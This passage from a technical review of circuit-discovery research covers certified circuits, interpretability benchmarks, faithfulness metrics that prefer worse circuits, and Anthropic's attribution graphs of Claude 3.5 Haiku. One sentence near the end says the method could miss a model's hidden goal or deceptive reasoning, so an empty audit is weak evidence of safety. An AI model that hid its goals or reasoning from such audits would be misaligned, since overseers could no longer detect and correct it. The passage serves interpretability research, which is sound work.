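Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability by keeping only the components that a discovery method selects consistently. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

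1. The researcher deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$ and runs the discovery method on the rest.
2. The researcher repeats this many times (1,000 in the paper) and counts how often the method selects each component.
3. A component enters the circuit if its selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%, after allowing for sampling error. If the rate at which the method leaves it out is above $\tau$, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. In all other cases the procedure abstains, and the component also stays out.

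The certificate covers any set of up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example. It works because a run that deletes the changed example gives the same result as before. With $p = 0.6$, this happens 60% of the time, so one change can move a component's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points. A component selected in over 95% of runs will still be selected in over 55%, which is a majority. With $r$ changes, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, which leads to

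$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $\tau = 0.95$, the certificate covers one change when $p = 0.6$ and 59 changes when $p = 0.99$.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged", but their proof establishes slightly less. It shows that most runs will still select a certified component after the changes, but not that the selection rate will stay above $\tau$. In the example above, the rate could fall from 95% to 55%, and an analyst who repeated the whole procedure on the changed dataset would then leave the component out.

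Certification made circuits smaller without making them less accurate. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits and the best EAP-IG circuits both answered every test prompt correctly on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, but the certified circuits had 58% and 75% fewer edges, respectively. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certification raised average accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 83% to 95%.

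The image results are weaker evidence that the circuits explain the model. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Circuits that differ this much from the model aren't faithful to it, although they are more useful for recognising the class.

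Extending this stability to more changes requires deleting more examples, which may leave the discovery method with too few. With only 50 images per class, the procedure abstained on 50% to 75% of components at the larger values of $r$. The language experiments used 100 prompts for discovery, so at a deletion rate of 99%, a run would keep one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none.

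The circuit may also become less complete. Suppose the model needs a component for only half of the prompts. If most runs use a single prompt, the method may select that component only about half the time, so the procedure will abstain and leave it out.

The certificate also covers only one of the analyst's choices, the set of examples, while the discovery method, ablation and metric stay fixed. In Mahale's grid, the random seed that selected the prompts had the least influence of the seven choices, and standardising it lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%. A certified circuit can still be wrong. If a discovery method ignored its examples and always returned the same wrong circuit, the procedure would certify every component in it.

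## Benchmarks, and scores that prefer the worse circuit

A discovery method can return the same circuit on every run and still be wrong. To measure how often a method is right, researchers need something to compare its circuits with. Some use published circuits, and some build networks that contain a known circuit. Others use no reference circuit and compare the discovered circuit's behaviour with the full model's.

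### Published circuits as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC partly against published circuits. They checked whether each edge in the graph belonged to the published circuit and whether ACDC had selected it. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

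The published circuits used as the reference for scoring ACDC were also found by patching. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) notes that earlier studies patched components away for as long as the metric held, which is the step that ACDC automates. When ACDC recovers a published circuit, two patching procedures agree, often using similar corrupted prompts. Both would miss a component whose output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. The agreement is good evidence that ACDC can replace the manual search, but weaker evidence that either search found the whole mechanism.

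Khadka relies on published circuits in this way. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to behaviours it hadn't been trained on. The resulting circuits contained all 7 components that earlier work had named for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. Khadka argues that because people found those components without using the policy's reward, recovering them shows that the circuits capture the real mechanism. But the earlier work used patching, and the reward is also a patching score.

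The count of recovered components is also easy to inflate. Each attention head in this graph has over 400 of the roughly 32,000 edges. The circuit for subject-verb agreement has 480 edges, and a random set of 480 would include at least one edge from any given head more than 99% of the time. If one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, random circuits would do about as well on this count as the trained policy. Khadka's other control, in which random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero, is more informative.

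Some published circuits also make poor answer keys. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested several by replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The indirect object circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, but the docstring circuit only 34%. A method that matched the docstring key perfectly would therefore have found a circuit that usually fails this test.

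### Faithful circuits with no published heads

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared recovery with behaviour directly. They used their software library, CircuitKIT, to run six discovery methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Three were ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. The fourth, EAP-GP, averages gradients along a path adapted to the model, and the fifth, IBCircuit, learns how much of each component to keep. The sixth, CD-T, splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network.

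The patching score in the table is measured with everything outside the circuit moved towards its value on the corrupted prompt, and the ablation score with everything outside the circuit set to zero. For both scores, 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. The fourth column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among the method's 15 highest-ranked components.

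| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads in top 15 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T has the best ablation score but finds none of the published heads, while EAP-GP finds the most heads but has the second-worst ablation score. Seth and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both overlap and faithfulness.

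CD-T's top 15 components include all 12 of the model's MLP layers, but the key lists only attention heads, so its zero doesn't mean that it found a rival mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated MLP layers one at a time, only the first had a large effect, but the model failed at the task when they ablated all the later ones together. CD-T may therefore have correctly ranked some components that the key omits. The circuits that produced the behavioural scores are also probably larger than 15 components, because an example run on the same model and task lists 46. CD-T's full circuit could include published heads that it ranked below the top 15.

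ACDC's low scores have a different cause. ACDC selects edges and determines how many to keep, but the comparison required a fixed number of whole components, so its output had to be converted. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to this conversion rather than to ACDC's search.

### Building a network around a known circuit

Researchers can avoid relying on earlier discoveries by building the mechanism into a network. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this from a short program written in a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, turns each operation into a head or an MLP layer, and sets the weights directly, without training. Several of the studies above used Tracr models that calculate the proportion of "x" or reverse a sequence.

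The circuit in a Tracr model is known because the model is compiled from a known program. But an ordinary model may represent several features in overlapping directions, contain backup copies of a mechanism and spread one step over many components. A Tracr model normally does none of this, and components that the program doesn't need do nothing. This makes it a fairly easy test, so a method that fails has a problem, but passing doesn't show that the method would work on an ordinary model.

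InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the networks more realistic by training them. The researcher starts with an algorithm, assigns each of its steps to a component of an ordinary transformer, and trains the network towards three goals:

1. It should give the right answers.
2. An interchange intervention on an assigned component should change the output as the algorithm predicts.
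3. When the researcher swaps the activation of any other component, the output should stay the same.

The weights are learned by gradient descent, as in an ordinary model, but the training forces a clean division between the circuit and the rest of the network, which nothing in a language model's training requires. Training these networks also makes them behave well when activations are swapped between inputs, but does not prepare them for activations set to zero. Resampling ablation makes the same kind of swap, so it may look more reliable on these networks than on ordinary ones.

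Even when a circuit has been planted in a network, which circuit counts as correct depends on how the researcher represents the network as a graph. InterpBench specifies which components belong to the circuit and keeps everything they send to the rest of the network. Geng and colleagues wanted to describe these circuits as sets of edges. In one network, copying only the listed connections gave 30 edges, but reproducing what the circuit does in InterpBench's own test required 587.

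### MIB and faithfulness at many sizes

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mainly uses behaviour instead of an answer key. Its four tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, though not every model on every task. The corrupted prompts are fixed, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the questions.

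A single faithfulness score depends on how large the researcher lets the circuit be. MIB therefore asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measures

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

at each size. Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it has the full model's logit difference. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two metrics are

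$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The two scores can disagree when a circuit outperforms the full model. For example, an indirect object identification circuit that omits the negative name movers might reach $f = 1.3$ (an invented figure), where $f = 1$ matches the full model. This would raise CPR but worsen CMD. The metrics therefore separate two meanings of faithfulness that earlier studies had often mixed.

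Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 on most tasks. A method would score roughly the same if its circuits containing half the model's edges or fewer recovered nothing. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more would score about 0.015.

The small circuits that researchers usually publish hardly affect either metric. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of sizes, so a method that recovers nothing at those sizes worsens its score by only about 0.01. ACDC's circuit for the greater-than task, for example, has 68 edges, about 0.2% of those in GPT-2 small. A CMD near zero is therefore good evidence that a method ranks edges sensibly overall, but little evidence about its smallest circuits.

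Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a planted circuit for the indirect object task. The table shows recovery of the planted circuit's edges alongside CMD scores for the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | Recovery of planted edges (AUROC) | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
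| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. Circuits made of edges did better than circuits made of whole components, probably because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

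Exact patching did surprisingly badly on two of the three networks, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

Recovery and behaviour tests rank some methods differently. Information flow routes, which select edges by the similarity of activations and use no interventions, recovered the planted edges as well as EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, but their circuits were much less faithful on the ordinary models. EAP with mean ablation recovered slightly more of the planted circuit than EAP with corrupted prompts, but had a far worse CMD on GPT-2 small. MIB ablates with corrupted prompts when it scores circuits, so methods that use them during discovery have an advantage, as Mueller and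 colleagues expected. Small differences in recovery mean little, because the scores come from one small network and the score for random rankings differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06.

MIB's second track concerns variables, such as whether an addition carries a one. When the network computes 17 + 25 with its carry taken from 30 + 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42. At each method's best layer in Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search (DAS) produced the predicted answer 65% of the time, a learned selection of ordinary neurons 58%, and a selection of sparse autoencoder features 55%. DAS trains its features to maximise this accuracy, which partly explains its lead. The neuron and feature selections were also trained to maximise it, but the autoencoder features still did no better than the neurons.

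### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Benchmarks based on behaviour rest on the assumption that the better of two circuits will get the better score. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption on fourteen tasks, four with published circuits in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might score better just by including more of the model.

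Each circuit received two measurements on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score $F$ was the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, under resampling, mean or zero ablation. The yardstick $Q$ was how often the circuit gave the model's answer, always under resampling. (For greater-than, $Q$ was how often the circuit chose a valid later year.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, a misranking is a pair for which

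$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They first made circuits without any discovery method, by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a reference circuit with others from the model. The table shows how often pairs of these edited circuits were misranked in the four language-model tasks. The last two columns use the logit difference and the probability difference between right and wrong answers instead of KL divergence.

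| Task | KL, resampling | KL, mean | KL, zero | Logit difference, zero | Probability difference, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 29.7% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% | 16.8% | 75.2% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 20.2% | 31.7% |

On greater-than, the KL score under zero ablation picks the worse circuit about half the time. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score is on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick. No metric is reliable on every task. The logit difference does better than KL on greater-than but misranks most indirect object pairs. Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit's logit difference to match the model's, but Geng and colleagues give a larger difference a higher score, so a circuit can gain by exceeding the model's.

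They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over the edges) 30 times on each task. The table compares circuits that the same method found for the same language-model task, scored by KL divergence.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
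| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling overstate the problem, because many of the misrankings are small. In half of them, the preferred circuit is worse by 0.67 points or less. For most of these tasks, each circuit is judged on 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is two answers, and a new set of test prompts could easily reverse which circuit counts as better. In only 36 of the 959 misrankings is the preferred circuit worse by five points or more. These make up 0.7% of all the pairs compared, while under zero ablation, misrankings of that size make up 9.5%.

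Checking several metrics gives limited protection against choosing the worse circuit. Across the three kinds of ablation, the worse circuit scored better on KL, logit difference and probability difference in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. If the metrics' errors were independent, this would happen in about 3%. All three metrics are computed from the same ablated runs and checked against the same noisy standard, so their errors tend to coincide.

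### How ablation changes the circuit it isolates

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs, and so in its working, that comes from ablating everything around it. It arises in four steps:

1. In the intact model, a component in the circuit reads a sum that includes the outputs of components outside the circuit.
2. To isolate the circuit, the researcher replaces those outside outputs with zeros, averages or values from another prompt.
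3. The component is still there, but it computes on different inputs and may give a different output.
4. Later components in the circuit read that output, so the change can grow or shrink on its way to the answer.

Suppose a component in the circuit computes $\text{ReLU}(s + b - 4)$. The signal $s$ comes from inside the circuit and is 3 when the answer is "Mary" and 1 when it is "John". The baseline $b$ comes from outside the circuit and depends only on sentence length. It is 3 for long sentences and 1 for short ones. In a long sentence, the component outputs 2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John".

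| Replacement for $b$ in a long sentence | Output for "Mary" | Output for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value from another long sentence, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value from a short sentence, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher has kept the component, but two of the four ablations stop it from working. A cruder circuit that didn't need $b$ would be unaffected and could score higher. Using values from real prompts doesn't prevent this, because a value that is normal in one sentence may be wrong for another.

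Another reading is that the circuit in the example is incomplete. If the component needs $b$, the part that supplies $b$ arguably belongs in the circuit, and the low score under zero ablation is correct. Whether it belongs there depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Geng and colleagues suggest that discovery methods should represent such dependencies explicitly and test whether their sources belong in the circuit.

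To test their explanation, they chose 100 pairs in which KL ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They kept the circuits unchanged and restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to ten random selections of signals at each of five sizes. A pair counted as repaired if any one selection made KL rank the better circuit higher on both the search prompts and the held-out prompts.

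This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally misranked under resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

The result shows that the order of two circuits can depend on a few signals that belong to neither. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes, because each pair had up to 50 chances to be repaired and a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied circuits. The held-out prompts guard against a selection that works only on the prompts used to find it, but not against this sensitivity. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it makes them wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also carry part of the answer, in which case the repaired score no longer measures the circuit alone. They chose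 the 100 pairs to cover many tasks and methods, so 96% isn't an estimate for misrankings in general.

### Whether the yardstick is right

$Q$ can't measure how a circuit behaves in the intact model, because running the circuit alone means replacing everything else. $Q$ does this by resampling, which also distorts the circuit's context. A disagreement between zero ablation and $Q$ therefore doesn't by itself show which is wrong. If $Q$ had been defined with zero ablation, resampling might have appeared to make the mistakes.

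For the misrankings under resampling, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement. They differ only in their prompts and in what they measure, so a difference in context can't explain why they disagree. Nor does the disagreement have to be an error. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%, and two circuits give these invented outputs:

| | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | KL divergence from the model | Same answer as the model |
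|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 48% | 52% | 0.01 | No |
| Circuit 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | Yes |

Circuit 1 scores better on KL and circuit 2 scores better on answer agreement, so this prompt would count towards a misranking. Circuit 1 is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how confident the model is, and circuit 2 to one who only needs to predict its choice. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures needn't agree, and describe their result as a failure relative to behaviour rather than to the true mechanism.

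The planted circuits provide a check that depends less on the yardstick, because the researchers know which circuit is intended. KL scored an edited circuit above the planted one, despite the edited circuit's lower $Q$, in 50 of 1,769 comparisons under resampling and in 539 under zero ablation. In one InterpBench network, all 30 circuits with 75% of their edges replaced outscored the planted circuit under zero ablation. The yardstick also tracks damage to these circuits fairly well. The planted versions agree with the model on 97% to 100% of answers, and agreement generally falls as the researchers replace more edges.

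This is good evidence against using KL with zero ablation to choose between circuits in these networks. But much of the problem comes from KL itself. In the same network, the planted circuit scored worse than edited ones in 129 of 180 comparisons by KL, but in only 13 by logit difference. KL has no upper limit, so a circuit that is confidently wrong scores far worse than one that has lost all information and guesses. Guessing evenly among 64 answers gives a KL of at most 4.2, but in a quarter of the 539 cases, the planted circuit's KL was worse by more than 48. Zero ablation probably makes the planted circuit confidently wrong, while a heavily damaged circuit is wrong with less confidence.

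A high $Q$ doesn't identify the planted circuit either. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model slightly more often, on average, than the planted circuit of the same size. To a researcher who had only the behavioural scores, EAP-IG's circuits would look like better explanations of those networks than the planted circuits.

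## Attribution graphs of production language models

Most of the tests described so far concern a behaviour that researchers chose in advance, often in a model as small as GPT-2. Commercial language models are far larger and have no reference circuit for comparison, and for many behaviours researchers have no hypothesis about the mechanism. In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to draw a circuit for a single prompt without such a hypothesis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

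### Replacing the MLP layers

The method uses learned features as components, because whole heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can take the place of the layer's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

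$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists how active that layer's features are, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises large numbers of active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

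The researchers then build a graph for one prompt:

1. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model".
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they take when the original model reads the prompt.
3. They add error terms, which are the differences between the true MLP outputs and the predicted ones.
4. They draw a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token, and connect the nodes with edges.
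5. They prune the graph and group similar features by hand.

After step 3, the "local" replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the edges simple. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

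where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight between them. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge is 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error term 0.5, the total is 4.5 (all invented figures).

To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares. In the example, "Texas" supplies 67% of the input, "say a capital" 22% and the error term 11%. If the matrix $P$ holds these shares for every pair of nodes, ignoring signs, then

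$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the answer, roughly a tenth of them.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers merge features that play a similar role into "supernodes" and publish a diagram of the ones they find most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the parts shown in these diagrams are enough to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic. The diagrams therefore have no score comparable to the indirect object circuit's 87%.

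### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

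The researchers tested this in Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer named capitals.

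The most specific test used a second graph, drawn for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The researchers ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and the model answered "Sacramento". As in an interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicts one particular answer, which a patch that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce by accident.

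The swap is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. It doesn't show how much the two-step path contributes when the model runs without intervention, because the researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation could override the shortcut. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

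Lindsey and colleagues tested another mechanism on a larger sample. They gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers made the change at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there led the model to write towards "habit" instead.

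The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the target word 70% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, since one of the lines they show as a success ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked the features.

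### How well the replacement matches the model

Case studies can't show how reliable the method is in general, so the two papers also report broader figures.

| What the researchers compared or counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token in the 18-layer model and in its replacement, without error terms | Same on 50% of prompts |
| Predicted and true MLP outputs | Normalised error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
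| One feature's influence on another in the graph, and the effect of ablating it | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Effects of a perturbation one layer later, in the local replacement and the original model | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| Prompts for which a graph of Haiku gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% on a deliberately hard sample, using only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text would probably be higher. However, their graphs describe the local replacement model, where error terms can account for much of the computation. In a graph for one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's tokens and 39% came from error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

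The perturbation test is more relevant to whether the two models work the same way. Even after one layer, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves at least 36% of the squared change unexplained. The match gets much worse over several layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries predicted the MLP outputs more accurately but did slightly worse on the direction of these effects and considerably worse on their size. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder has learned the model's own mechanism.

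The last row of the table is the researchers' own rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as success cases and existence proofs. The examples can show that a mechanism occurs in Haiku, but not how often.

### What the interventions can confirm

Researchers intervene in the original model, so the results can contradict the graph, but some of the predictions they test can hardly fail. The researcher picks a range of layers, computes the MLP outputs there with the chosen features altered, and holds those outputs fixed. The rest of the model responds only in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns.

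Suppose the range in the invented example extends to the layer where "say Austin" reads the residual stream. If normalisation also stays fixed, changing the activation of "Texas" from 2 to −2 must change its edge from 3 to −3 and lower the input to "say Austin" from 4.5 to −1.5. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects like this are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

The ablations covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so direct effects on features in those layers were guaranteed. The informative predictions are about later steps, such as whether a weaker "say Austin" feature then changes the answer. The correlation of 0.72 combines both kinds of prediction.

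The researchers also use the transcoder's features in the test, altering some and looking for a response in later ones, so the transcoder's errors can affect both the graph and the test. Readable feature labels don't rule out such errors, since dictionaries trained on random networks can also produce readable labels. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's output, which doesn't depend on the transcoder.

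They also chose the labels and groups before measuring effects, so they could not regroup features to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of intervention strengths as ad hoc. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual values. Running the same search on random groups of features would show how much of the effect comes from choosing the best range and strength.

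Some intervention results don't fit a simple account. Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention hides part of the mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attends there. An analysis of induction heads would show that the model attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, the graph of a multiple-choice question shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it recognised B as the right answer.

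Graphs also include only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the features for being unable to answer were inactive, but an ordinary graph omits them.

The transcoder may also split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand compensates for this, but makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

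A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps because its features write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a sequence in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If the original model uses that sequence, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

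Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against overstating the method's readiness for safety audits. The method might reveal a hidden goal or deceptive reasoning, but it has a significant chance of missing them. In their view, a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Replications and comparisons

With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released a library that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, describes several replications. In Gemma-2-2B, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas again activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, alongside direct shortcuts. The finding therefore isn't limited to Haiku, but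 the replication used the same kind of graph and involved some of the original researchers.

A comparison with a mechanism already found by other means is more informative. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that some of the model's neurons suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. Goodfire then drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

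The graph led to relevant features, but they work differently from the neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" mainly promotes large numbers, whatever year the prompt contains. It promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and it promotes numbers from about 10 to 30.

Many features like these could together produce the behaviour that Hanna and colleagues saw in single neurons. Goodfire selected features from one prompt, so it would have missed those for other starting years. The joint post suggests that the narrow features probably result from training the transcoder to be sparse. If so, the graph partly describes how the transcoder divides up the computation.

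Addition raises the same problem. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead contain "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

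Ameisen and colleagues offer another reason for the lookup features. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" without an intermediate step. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so the lookup features may reflect a real intermediate step, even if they don't capture the geometry.

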